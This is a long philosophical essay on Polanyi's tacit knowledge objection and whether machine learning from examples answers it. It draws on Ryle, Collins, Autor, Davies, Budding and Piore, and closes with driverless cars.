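# Polanyi's Paradox and Machine Learning: Does Learning from Examples Answer the Tacit Knowledge Objection?

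## What Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge, and the objection to machines drawn from it

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows and uses but cannot fully put into words. Most adults can pick out a friend in a crowd, but very few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do the same. The term comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born physical chemist who worked in Britain and turned to philosophy in middle life. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For decades, programming a computer meant writing out, step by step, what it was to do, and people can hardly write out what they cannot tell. The economist David Autor named Polanyi's observation "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), and thought it foretold much of the history of computerisation over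 the previous five decades.

The tacit knowledge objection is the argument that a machine cannot be given an ability whose rules nobody can state. Machine learning has put this argument in doubt, because engineers fit a model to examples and write no rules for the task. How far the objection still holds depends a good deal on the meaning of "cannot tell", a phrase Polanyi used for several different things.

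### How tacit knowing works

Polanyi's favourite example of tacit knowledge was recognising a face. We can recognise an acquaintance among a thousand people, even a million, but usually cannot tell how. Polanyi's earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) describes how the British police tried to get round this with a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness chose the nearest matches and the police assembled them into a composite picture, but it served only as one clue among others. Polanyi adds the case of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only when he saw a film of Gold walking about.

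His other standard examples were driving and the knowledge people have of their own bodies. A thorough knowledge of the theory of the car does not make someone a driver, and knowing physiology differs from knowing one's own body from the inside. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) imagines someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. This person still has to find the parts shown in the illustrations, sit at the wheel and try to drive. As the skill grows, the text recedes to the back of the driver's mind. Polanyi also imagines a physiologist who maps everything that happens in the eyes and brain of a man looking at something, but who does not see what the man sees by doing so.

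Polanyi drew his explanation from Gestalt psychology, the school that studied how people perceive wholes. Someone who moves a hand back and forth in front of their eyes sees one hand of constant size, shape and colour, although the light reaching the eye keeps changing. The person relies on many clues without attending to them, such as objects at the edge of the visual field, the pull of the eye muscles and signals from the inner ear. Polanyi said that the person has *focal* awareness of the hand and *subsidiary* awareness of the clues, and attends *from* the clues *to* the hand. Looking at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper shows that these clues matter. The finger seems to swell as it moves closer, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally keep its apparent size steady.

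Polanyi thought skills had the same structure. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on dozens of small muscle movements without noticing any one of them. Someone first using a stick to feel their way in the dark notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and feel the far end of the stick touching things. Polanyi thought this process could also be reversed. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers can become unable to play, and anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to the movement of their lips will find that the word loses its meaning.

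People cannot tell what they rely on for two reasons. Some clues lie below the threshold of awareness. A person could observe other clues, but only by looking *at* them, and then they stop serving as clues. This second reason shows only that nobody can give a skilled performance and inspect its parts at the same time. It leaves open whether the performer could describe the parts afterwards, or whether an observer could. Polanyi conceded that motion studies identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and he thought them useful in training, provided that the learner put the pieces together again.

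Polanyi found experimental support in work done around 1950 by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, which he saw as a small, controlled case of knowing without being able to tell. Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked, they could not say which syllables preceded it. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 but accepted it in 1960.

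Polanyi applied the account to faces, swimming, medical diagnosis, the use of words, the recognition of other minds and the discovery of scientific theories. Preston (2022) argues that it handles some of these problems better than others, and that Polanyi was wrong to find a common pattern in all of them. If that is right, a program's success with faces would be poor evidence about, say, scientific judgement, because the two might have little in common beyond being called tacit.

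### Three senses of "cannot tell"

The philosopher Tim Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the "can" in Polanyi's slogan is unclear. The slogan could mean that we cannot tell everything we know at any one time, or that there are things we could never tell. The examples support three readings, some of which make more trouble for a programmer than others.

Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has yet put it into words. People could swim before anyone filmed and analysed the strokes of good swimmers, though no book explained how they kept afloat. Polanyi insisted that such later discoveries do not refute him, because people already knew how to swim. This is a fair point about swimmers, but it gives a programmer reason only to wait for the research, not to give up.

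*This person cannot say it.* The subjects of Lazarus and McCleary could not name the shock syllables, but the experimenters had a list of them. Cycling is similar. Polanyi himself supplies the rule: to correct a lean of angle α, the rider must steer into a curve, on the side of the lean, whose radius r is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle,

r ∼ v²/α.

In the simplest physics, the constant is one over the acceleration due to gravity, so a rider travelling at 5 metres per second who tips by 5 degrees needs to follow a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. Polanyi correctly said that no one can learn to ride from this formula. But the sociologist Harry Collins, whom Thornton quotes, concluded that a robot with much faster reactions than a human being might well use it to ride.

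Polanyi's argument for the stronger claim, that tacit knowledge cannot be said at all, concerns teaching. A pupil must work out what a teacher's instructions mean in practice. The teacher can add definitions, but definitions of words for outward things ultimately rely on pointing at examples, and the pupil has to grasp what the teacher means to pick out. Further instructions would require the same effort again. For Polanyi, what the pupil works out in this way is something the teacher could not tell. He concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

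### Ryle's distinction and Collins's three kinds

Twenty years before *The Tacit Dimension*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had worked on a related question. In a 1945 lecture, and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is the case. He argued that the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it leads to a regress. People can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a dull one every maxim he can think of. The dull player memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because he does not see when each applies.

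Polanyi claimed that know-how resists description, whereas Ryle claimed that having the description is not the same as having the ability. Ryle's point would stand even if somebody had written down every rule of good chess. The two claims amount to much the same in practice for human learners, but not for machines. A cyclist who has memorised the balance formula still cannot ride, but a controller with sensors for speed and angle can compute the radius and steer. Engineers know how to make a machine act on a rule that uses only quantities it can measure. A rule such as "leave more room when the road looks treacherous" is harder to implement because it does not specify what to measure.

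In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of making each explicit. He restates the differences more bluntly in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Sometimes people keep secrets. In other cases, which Collins calls mismatched saliences, an expert never mentions something because they do not realise a newcomer needs to hear it. His example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that British laboratories were trying to copy from American ones in the early 1970s. He visited six of the seven British laboratories involved and found that no scientist had succeeded from written sources alone, and that everyone who built a working laser had been in personal contact with someone who already had one. Collins later judged that much of what passed between them was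 relational knowledge that anyone could have written down had they known it was wanted.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in human bodies and brains, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. The rider cannot describe how he balances, but scientists can in principle, and a machine may then be able to balance too.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society and its shared ways of judging. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Engineers can mechanise much of the baker's work, but Collins argues that they cannot mechanise the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because the community sets that standard. He thinks nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning by incremental steps from present knowledge, but he explicitly declines to predict that it will never happen.

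Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together. A single trade can include knowledge that a programmer could get by asking, knowledge that can't be programmed until physiology advances, and knowledge that nobody has a method for programming. The three also feel alike to learners, who have to spend time with people who already know in each case, and this may be why earlier writers did not distinguish them.

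Thornton objects that Collins's scheme changes the subject. He argues that whether a typist's knowledge of the keyboard is tacit should depend on how the typist grasps it, whereas on Collins's scheme the existence of a typing machine makes that knowledge less tacit. He makes a related complaint about the lasers. Some builders copied a short lead from an existing model when nobody knew that its length mattered, and Thornton asks who had the supposedly tacit knowledge in that case. These seem sound as criticisms of a theory of human knowledge. But someone who wants to build a machine is asking about the task, and for that purpose Collins is right to ask whether anyone at all could make the knowledge explicit.

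### The objection as an argument

The tacit knowledge objection has this form:

1. Some human ability is tacit: the people who have it cannot state the rules by which they exercise it.
2. A machine gets an ability only if someone states the rules for it.
3. Nobody can state the rules for this ability.
4. Therefore no machine can have it.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is meant to support premise 3, and how well it does so depends on what "cannot tell" means. If it means that the performer cannot state the rules, an observer may still be able to, as the bicycle formula shows. If it means that nobody has stated them so far, the argument shows only that no machine has the ability yet. The full conclusion requires that the rules cannot be stated at all, and Polanyi's general reason for thinking so proves too much. He held that every explicit statement needs tacit understanding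 before anyone can apply it. That applies to the rules of long division as much as to reading faces, and machines do long division. A defender of premise 3 therefore needs a further reason, specific to the ability in question, why no one could state its rules. Collins believes he has one for collective knowledge, which is that it depends on living in a society.

Premise 2 is a claim about engineering, and for a long time it described the usual practice fairly well. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, describes rule-based AI as the manipulation of formal symbols by predetermined logical rules, and notes that such systems tended to fail outside carefully specified contexts. Rule-based AI was never the only approach, though. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a device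 that learned to sort simple patterns from examples. Many years later, optimists about machine learning argued that it makes premise 2 false, since a system can learn from examples what nobody has stated. Autor was more cautious, and in 2014 he still saw the paradox as an obstacle to automating many jobs.

Polanyi's own argument about computers differs from the objection, though the two share a step. He thought that cybernetics' claim to generate thought and feeling assumed that mental processes consist of performances that can be identified explicitly and that a computer could therefore reproduce. He rejected that assumption. He also argued that even if a machine perfectly imitated the behaviour that goes with thinking and feeling, we would be right to deny that it thinks or feels, because we know a mind only as something at work in a living body. This argument allows for a machine that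 does everything a person does, but denies that the machine would thereby have a mind.

The difference matters for recent verdicts on neural networks. Thalmann concludes that a trained network plausibly has a thin, performance-based know-how within its domain but lacks tacit knowing in Polanyi's full sense. This is because its integration of clues results from mathematical optimisation, nobody *means* anything by it, and the network has no body through which to dwell in the world. He adds that a network does not have tacit knowledge merely because no one can read its workings. One can accept all of this and still think that the network has the ability that the objection said no machine could have.

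The version of the objection about values has mattered most to people who worry about how AI systems will behave. People who act well often cannot state what good conduct requires. They recognise cruelty or tactlessness when they meet it, much as they recognise a face, and Polanyi thought that people apply moral teachings tacitly once they have made them their own. If good conduct is not codifiable, meaning that no set of general rules gives the right answer in every case without further judgement, a programmer's list of rules will give the wrong answer in some cases. An *objective function*, a formula that scores outcomes and that the machine is built to maximise, has the same problem, because somebody has to write the formula.

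The argument about values goes further than the original objection, because on this view people cannot even state what counts as success. Nobody can explain how to balance a bicycle in a way a beginner can use, but anybody can say that success means the bicycle stays up. An engineer who has that test can let a machine try things until it passes. Chess also has a clear test, since the rules settle who has won. A machine that learns to ride a bicycle or win at chess therefore does not yet answer the argument about values.

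### Learning from examples

In Polanyi's account, people acquire tacit knowledge largely through examples. He says medical students struggle for weeks to make out true shapes in a lung X-ray, and they learn by practising on cases under a teacher's guidance. The standard method of machine learning is broadly similar, though it works by arithmetic.

Suppose engineers want a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collect many thousands of images, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" by radiologists. These labels are called the *ground truth* because the engineers treat them as correct in training and testing, even if the radiologists were wrong. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. It takes the brightness values of an image as input and outputs a probability that the patient has pneumonia. At first the parameters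 are more or less random, so the outputs are worthless.

An error measure, or *loss*, then scores each output against the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gave it 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. Calculus shows, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the program shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it:

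new parameter = old parameter − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that parameter),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection, many times. Nobody writes down what pneumonia looks like. The engineers do write down the learning procedure, in full detail, but it contains nothing about lungs.

A model can reach a low loss by fitting accidental features of its training images, so engineers hold back some labelled images and test the model on those. A model's *generalisation* is its performance on cases it was not trained on. A good score on the held-back images is evidence that the model will do well on new images from similar hospitals and machines, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on others.

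Language models begin with the same procedure but a different source of labels. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. In *pretraining*, engineers run it over a very large body of text and adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. That token serves as the label, so no one has to label the text by hand. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. People write good replies to sample requests, and engineers train the model to reproduce them. Raters then pick the better of two replies, and engineers adjust the model towards the kind of replies raters prefer, often using a second model that predicts their choices. Developers also train models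 on problems where a program can check the result, such as computer code that must pass a set of tests. This last method doesn't need a recorded human judgement of each answer, but someone must still specify the test.

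## Autor's reply that machines can learn what nobody can state

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, written for a Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2014, Autor tried to explain why computers had taken over some kinds of work and hardly touched others. In 2003 he, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had defined a *routine* task as one that follows an exhaustive set of rules. Bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work consist largely of such tasks, and these middle-ranking jobs declined as computing became cheaper. Managers and cleaners were much harder to replace, because nobody could write down the steps of leading a team or tidying a cupboard.

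Autor therefore relied heavily on the paradox to explain who had kept their jobs. In the last main section of the paper, he discussed whether engineers were finding a way past it.

### Two ways past the paradox

Autor described two approaches engineers take to tasks whose rules nobody knows. He wrote that what he called *environmental control* "bows to" the paradox, while machine learning attempts an "end-run around it".

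Environmental control means changing the surroundings so that a machine doesn't need an ability it lacks. Robots install windscreens on an assembly line, but technicians replace broken ones because every damaged frame needs different adjustments. Cars run well only on smooth surfaces, so people have paved a large area of land for them. In warehouses that use the Kiva system, which Amazon bought in 2012, robots carry whole shelves across a level floor to a human worker, and a laser pointer shows the worker which item to take. Autor thought that even Google's experimental car relied on environmental control, and he likened it to a train running on invisible tracks. The car compared its sensor readings with maps on which engineers had marked every road and signal by hand, and it returned control to a person when the road differed from the map.

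All these machines do useful work without acquiring the ability that a person would have used. A Kiva robot can't pick a shirt out of a box, but the warehouse is laid out so that it never has to. Automating a job is therefore poor evidence against the tacit knowledge objection unless one looks at how the engineers did it, because the machine may lack the skill that people used.

Machine learning is a more direct challenge, because engineers train the program on examples of people doing the task successfully. Autor hedged in 2014, writing that such programs "may potentially" work out how to do things that programmers had failed to automate.

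### The chair

Autor's example was recognising a chair. A programmer might list the features of a chair, such as legs, arms, a seat and a back, and have the machine accept whatever has all of them. The list excludes stools, armless chairs and chairs on a solid base. If the programmer makes the back optional, the list admits some tables. Each repair that admits more real chairs also admits more things that aren't chairs, and the programmer has no obvious place to stop. Yet a schoolchild makes very few mistakes. Nobody can say what the child knows that the list leaves out, and Autor took this to be Polanyi's paradox.

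Labelled images make the list unnecessary. A program can use a large collection of pictures in which people have marked the chairs to estimate which attributes make people more or less likely to call an object a chair. If the statistical model is good enough, the program will also recognise chairs whose shapes and materials differ somewhat from those in the pictures. Autor called this a brute-force technique and compared it to what psychologists call "dustbowl empiricism", the collection of correlations without a theory to explain them.

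In this procedure, people still tell the machine their verdicts, one case at a time, and they can do this without knowing how they reach them. The procedure works because giving a verdict is much easier than stating the rule behind it. It also depends on the verdicts being good, which hardly anyone would question in the case of chairs.

### Autor's doubts in 2014

Autor was not very impressed with the results. He found translation programs, voice commands and film recommendations sometimes uncannily good, usually mediocre, and occasionally incomprehensible. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Autor acknowledged that these were early products, but he also had more fundamental doubts.

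Autor suspected that a program might never learn from pictures, however many it had, that people build chairs to sit on. He drew on Grabner and colleagues (2011), who argued that people recognise chairs partly by reasoning about whether an object suits a human body. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, but anyone who thinks about sitting on one will rule it out. Most recognition programs of the time did not reason this way, and Autor doubted that engineers could easily build one that did so in general. A program that could reason about chairs might need other abilities for bicycles, where the rider has to balance while moving.

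He also reported a disagreement among computer scientists. Some expected brute-force learning to match or exceed people as data and computing power grew. Others suspected that it would be right on average but miss many of the most important and informative exceptions. Autor used the chair example to give the sceptics some support. A program that has learned only what chairs usually look like should do worst on the objects that show what a chair is for, and if such objects are rare, its average score can still be high.

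In a footnote, Autor called it a lovely irony that the programs can't tell programmers why they do what they do either. If he meant this as an objection to the reply, it is an odd one, because the people who supplied the labels could recognise chairs without being able to explain how. The objection has more force in jobs that require explanations.

### What he said in 2022 and 2024

Eight years later, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, Autor (2022) returned to the chair example and wrote that AI could now "solve" the problem, putting the word in quotation marks. He again cited Grabner and colleagues' point that a chair is something suitable for sitting. He had earlier used it as a reason to doubt that a program could learn from pictures, but now he used it to help explain why written rules fail, since "suitable for sitting" is as hard to define as "chair".

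The evidence supports only part of this change of mind. Programs classify tagged pictures of chairs very accurately, so evidently nobody has to teach a program about sitting for it to sort such pictures. But most things that people photograph and tag as chairs look like chairs, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that a program could tell which of several crates a heavy guest could safely sit on. People who know what chairs are for can usually make a fair attempt at that.

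The 2022 paper also turns the footnote about black boxes into a main point. Autor wrote that Polanyi's paradox survives "with a twist". Programmers once struggled to give computers tacit knowledge, he argued, but computers now acquire it and in almost all cases can't pass it on to people in explicit form. He had also become less receptive to the complaint that AI misses the context of important decisions. He thought the complaint would be convincing if people made such decisions reliably, but the evidence strongly suggests that they don't. This is a reasonable answer where human judgement is demonstrably poor, but it helps less with tasks like recognizing chairs, which people hardly ever get wrong.

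By 2024 Autor had dropped most of his hedging. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, an article for the magazine *Noema*, Autor (2024) called AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". He presented it as the reverse of earlier computing, which followed rules faultlessly but failed at any task that needed tacit knowledge. He compared a conventional program to a classical musician who plays only the notes on the page, and AI to a jazz player. He also credited AI with *expert judgment*, meaning the ability to adapt a procedure to a particular case, as a gunsmith once filed each part to fit one musket.

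Autor's evidence did not fully support this claim. His everyday examples of expert judgement were an email program that finishes a sentence, a watch that checks whether its wearer has fallen, and a car that steers itself back into its lane. He also cited experiments in which programmers, writers and customer-service agents worked faster or better with AI tools, but these measured people's performance with the tools rather than what the tools had learned. In another experiment, radiologists did no better with AI help, although the AI's predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of them. Autor attributed this to doctors not knowing when to trust the predictions.

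Autor remained cautious in some respects. He thought that robots able to do physical work cheaply in unpredictable places were still a distant prospect. He also thought that an untrained person should not try to insert a catheter with AI guidance, because sooner or later the procedure will fail to go as planned. He described the article as a claim about what people could achieve with AI, not a forecast.

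### The reply in four premises

Autor never set out his reply as a formal argument. To answer the tacit knowledge objection in full, it needs something like these premises:

1. The only thing that stops people from giving a machine a tacit ability is that they cannot tell it the rules.
2. People who have the ability can perform it, and others can record the performances or the verdicts.
3. A learner can infer from the record what the performers rely on.
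4. What the learner infers is the competence itself.

If all four are true, a machine can acquire a tacit ability although nobody ever states its rules.

Autor's own remarks about robots count against the first premise as a general claim. A machine that cleans hotel rooms needs cheap, dexterous hands as well as a way to learn, and no number of examples will provide the hands. The premise is more plausible for judging and classifying, the abilities that much of the debate concerns.

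The premise about recording looks safe for chairs, since anyone can label a picture, but less safe where experts form their judgement in ways that leave no record. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harry Collins and a co-author named Thorne argued in 2026 that scientists decide which papers to take seriously based on talk within small, closed groups of specialists. Language models learn from written text and can't currently access those conversations. Somebody might record them, but that depends on what the community is willing to let others hear rather than on engineering alone, and for many kinds of work the recordings don't exist.

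Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the last two premises, about what a learner gets from the record once it has one.

### Whether there are hidden rules to infer

In the abstract of *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor describes learning machines as "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". This suggests that a child who recognises chairs has a rule in its mind and applies it without noticing, but can't report it. The machine would then reconstruct the rule from the child's judgements about which objects are chairs, as a spectator might work out the rules of a card game by watching it.

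On Polanyi's account, the child attends from a great many clues to the chair without applying any such rule to them. A card player can usually recite the rules of the game, and even one who has forgotten the wording learned rules that somebody wrote down, whereas the child never had any rules for recognizing chairs. If Polanyi is right, "the rules that we tacitly apply" do not exist, so a learner can't infer them.

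Autor's reply can still hold if he drops the word "apply". A rule may describe people's behaviour even if they aren't following it. A cyclist's steering roughly fits the formula for balancing, though no cyclist consults it. Similarly, the labels people give to a million objects will have regularities, and a learner needs only some formula that reproduces them. In the section on machine learning, unlike in the abstract, Autor claims only that the program finds attributes that go with the label "chair".

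The third premise can therefore be read modestly, as claiming that a learner can find some way to reach the verdicts that people give, or ambitiously, as claiming that it finds people's own way and uses the same clues. The modest reading is enough to refute the claim that a machine gets an ability only if someone states the rules for it, because a program that sorts chairs correctly has that ability however it does the sorting. The ambitious reading matters when people want to rely on the program in situations that the examples didn't cover, because two methods that give the same verdicts on the examples may give different ones there.

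In a sense, training even produces a stated rule. The finished model is a formula with definite numbers, which an engineer could print out. Anyone with enough time could work through the printout with pencil and paper and classify any picture as the model would, without learning anything about chairs. So the claim that nobody can state the rules for recognising chairs should be limited to rules that a person could understand. That narrower claim may well be true, but machines can apply formulas that people can't understand.

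Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to draw a much stronger conclusion from the failure of readable rules, namely that no complete set of them can exist for a language model. Cheng argues that such a set would amount to an expert system, a program built from if-then rules that specialists dictate, and that expert systems have proved weaker than language models. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the weakness of the rules people managed to write by questioning experts doesn't show how good a set of rules might be if researchers could extract it from a trained model.

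In 1976 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, answered Polanyi's claim that discovery needs tacit foreknowledge. Simon held that solving a problem takes a generator, which produces candidate solutions, and a test, which recognises a correct one. He expected the generator to follow rules of thumb that people could state. Chuma and colleagues, who are promoting a computer memory of their own design, trace these ideas through later systems. AlphaGo learned the game of Go partly from expert games and partly by playing itself, with the rules of the game as the test. AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs, and a program called Lean checks them. In both systems, a learned network guides the search in ways nobody can state. Chuma and colleagues conclude that Simon was right about the generator and the test but wrong about the rules of thumb, and that an exact test moves the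 tacit part of the work without removing it.

That conclusion fits Autor's 2022 remark about computers that know more than they can tell us. It also qualifies his 2024 remark that AI does not respect rules, because a system that includes a proof checker has to follow them.

### Getting the same results and having the knowledge

The fourth premise is that the learner infers the competence itself. One reason to doubt this is that good results reveal little about how a machine got them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its results fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and dogs have floppy ones, but they fit equally well the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones. Testing the network on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would distinguish between the two rules.

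Budding also recalls a real case from Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019). Their image classifier recognised horses well, but for some pictures it relied on a watermark that appeared on the horse photographs in the training set. The test pictures came from the same source and had the watermark too, so relying on it did not lower the test scores. Few people would say that this program had learned to recognise horses, because its answers were right for a reason unrelated to horses, as removing the watermark would show.

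In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a standard for judging when a system does more than produce the right results. The standard falls between merely conforming to a rule and having the rule written down inside the system. Davies called this tacit knowledge, in a technical sense that concerns the internal structure producing the system's behaviour, not whether the system can put anything into words.

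Suppose a toy language has ten names and ten verbs, and every sentence joins one name to one verb, giving 100 possible sentences. One machine translates them by looking them up in a table with 100 entries. Another has 20 components, one for each word, and combines their outputs. The two machines produce identical translations, and both conform to the 20 word-by-word rules that a linguist would write, but only the second has a part corresponding to each rule. If its component for the name "Anna" fails, all ten sentences about Anna go wrong, whereas a damaged table entry spoils only one sentence. Adding an eleventh verb requires one new component in the second machine but ten new entries in the table.

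Davies would credit the machine with components with tacit knowledge of the rules, and he laid down three constraints:

- *Semantic description*: it must be possible to describe the machine's inputs and outputs by what they mean, for instance as "the word for Anna".
- *Causal systematicity*: where a group of responses follows a common pattern, a common cause inside the machine must produce them, as one component produces the translation of "Anna" in all ten sentences.
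- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs in such a group must share some internal feature that sets the common cause to work.

He denied that neural networks meet these constraints. A network typically spreads its work over many units at once. It has no separate part for each rule, and its inputs have no shared feature that would engage such a part, so a rule-based description of it is at best approximately true. By Davies's standard, the network therefore belongs in the same class as the look-up table, although the network can often deal with new sentences and the table never can. Someone might take that as a reason to doubt the standard as much as the network.

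Budding argues that today's language models can meet the constraints. She points to features of the transformer, the design most of them share, which Davies could not have considered in 1990. Her evidence includes an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who located where a model seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and altered the model so that it placed the tower in Berlin. The change also affected related answers. For example, the altered model's answer to a prompt about walking to the tower included passing the Brandenburg Gate, a Berlin landmark. One change shifted a group of answers in a consistent direction, as breaking the component for "Anna" would, which would not happen in a table of separate answers.

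Budding describes her evidence as preliminary, and she adapts the constraints to fit current systems, so her disagreement with Davies is partly about what the test should be. She also acknowledges a dispute over whether such structure counts as knowledge at all. A speaker can have the structure for a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state the rule.

The experiment is also limited as support for Autor's fourth premise, because anyone can state where the Eiffel Tower is. If a model has tacit knowledge of that fact in Davies's sense, we learn how it stores something people can tell. We don't learn whether a model trained on people's verdicts about chairs, or on doctors' diagnoses, has a comparable structure for what those people can't tell. Budding herself observes that once researchers have found and described a rule inside a network, the rule is tacit only in the sense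 that finding it took a lot of work. An experiment that edits a known fact can't reveal much about the harder possibility, which is a structure that guides the model's behaviour but that nobody could describe even in principle.

Davies's standard makes Autor's old worry about purpose more exact. One program might have a single internal structure that responds to whether a body could rest on an object, while another combines thousands of unconnected associations between textures, outlines and the word "chair". The two might score the same on a million tagged pictures. The program with the single structure has a much better claim to the child's competence, and it should recognize unusual chairs more reliably. Engineers couldn't tell from those scores alone which program they had built. They would have to examine its internal workings or test it on objects that the two programs would classify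 differently.

The tacit knowledge objection still fails in its original form, but Autor's 2024 claim that AI acquires tacit knowledge needs more support than good results on familiar cases. A program that lacked the competence but happened to imitate it would get much the same results on those cases as a program that had it.

### Knowledge that changes while people use it

All four premises assume that the competence already exists, complete, in the people whose performances are recorded. Michael Piore, an emeritus economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this gets tacit knowledge wrong. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, first prepared for a 2019 conference, he objects to dividing jobs into separate tasks and asking which of them a machine could do. This habit leads economists to think of skill as a stock that workers build up and carry around. Piore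 thinks tacit knowledge is closer to a language, which a community shares and alters by speaking it.

Piore's view comes from watching factories install new machinery. As a doctoral student, he expected the equipment to come with a blueprint for running it. Instead, the engineers or the sellers ran it first, together with the plant's maintenance workers, and gradually handed it over to people with less schooling. These operators came to understand the work in their own way but had great trouble putting that understanding into words. They also altered the machines to make them easier to run and changed how they worked with one another. Piore counts this as invention because the operators ended up with knowledge that the engineers who designed the equipment did not have.

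He connects it with the Swedish ironworks at Horndal, where productivity rose by about two per cent a year for fifteen years, or roughly a third in all, without new investment. The economist Kenneth Arrow attributed the rise to learning by doing. The figure doesn't measure how much of the improvement was tacit or how much of it the workers shared. Piore's case rests more on close observation of people at work. Natasha Iskander, for example, studied builders from several Asian countries who worked at great heights in Qatar without a common language. They kept their balance by coordinating their movements and supporting one another. A task-by-task description would list each man's movements separately and could easily leave out this cooperation.

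Piore reads Autor as holding that machines will never fully replace the human capacity for tacit knowledge. The 2014 paper doesn't go that far; Autor called the challenges immense and reported that researchers disagreed about the long run. Unlike many critics of AI, Piore concedes that he thinks machine learning may reach tacit knowledge more easily than formal knowledge, because it looks for correlations with problems that people have already solved. He therefore objects less to the end-run itself than to the idea that one could complete it by capturing a fixed body of skill.

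The objection applies most strongly to the premise about recording. A set of examples records how people did the work up to a certain date. If a machine's operators later change their methods, a model trained on the old examples will keep following the old methods, and nothing in its training marks them as out of date. Autor could fairly answer that engineers can retrain the model on newer examples, and that much work, such as identifying chairs, changes slowly enough for this to suffice.

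Retraining needs new examples, though, and these come from people who still do the work and learn it from one another. Piore cites Matthew Beane's study of surgical training, in which students first watched, then assisted, then took over procedures and eventually taught others. Surgical robots disrupted that sequence. If learned systems take over the tasks beginners used to practise on, fewer people may become skilled enough to produce the examples the next system would need.

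## How far learning from examples has captured perceptual, motor and professional skill

Anyone who argues that machines could learn ethical judgement from examples has to rely on what machines have already learned that way. Driving is a good place to start because Polanyi used it to illustrate tacit knowledge and two later writers made predictions about it.

According to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, claimed that computers could never drive cars because driving relied on human skills that nobody could spell out as explicit instructions. Collins also expected computers to fail. He allowed that a machine might balance a bicycle, but thought that getting through traffic took social knowledge, such as how to settle who goes first by catching another driver's eye. Lowney reports Collins as saying that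 computers would never manage it, which is a stronger claim than Collins usually makes about collective knowledge.

Dreyfus's prediction failed because he assumed that a machine needs stated rules. Lowney thinks that neither man was really wrong, since a neural network combines its inputs in a way that resists being spelled out, much as Polanyi's clues do. That may be a good defence of the view that driving can't be made fully explicit, but not of a prediction about what computers would do. Collins's prediction is harder to judge, because it depends on how the cars behave when driving requires understanding people.

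### Driverless cars in 2026

The car Autor described in 2014 came from a project that Google began in 2009 and that is now Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By November 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Learned models now do much of the work of driving Waymo's cars. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the early system used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Waymo (2026) now prefers fewer models and lets the data determine what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors", meaning engineers' assumptions about what matters. Waymo has thus adopted Autor's end-run around Polanyi's paradox. It does not use a single network that turns camera images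 straight into steering commands, because engineers would find it hard to understand how such a network made its decisions.

The cars also learn from more than recordings of good driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a group of models, called the Critic, that grade driving, identify problems and produce signals for training other models. A system trained partly on grades could in principle drive better than the people whose driving it first learned from.

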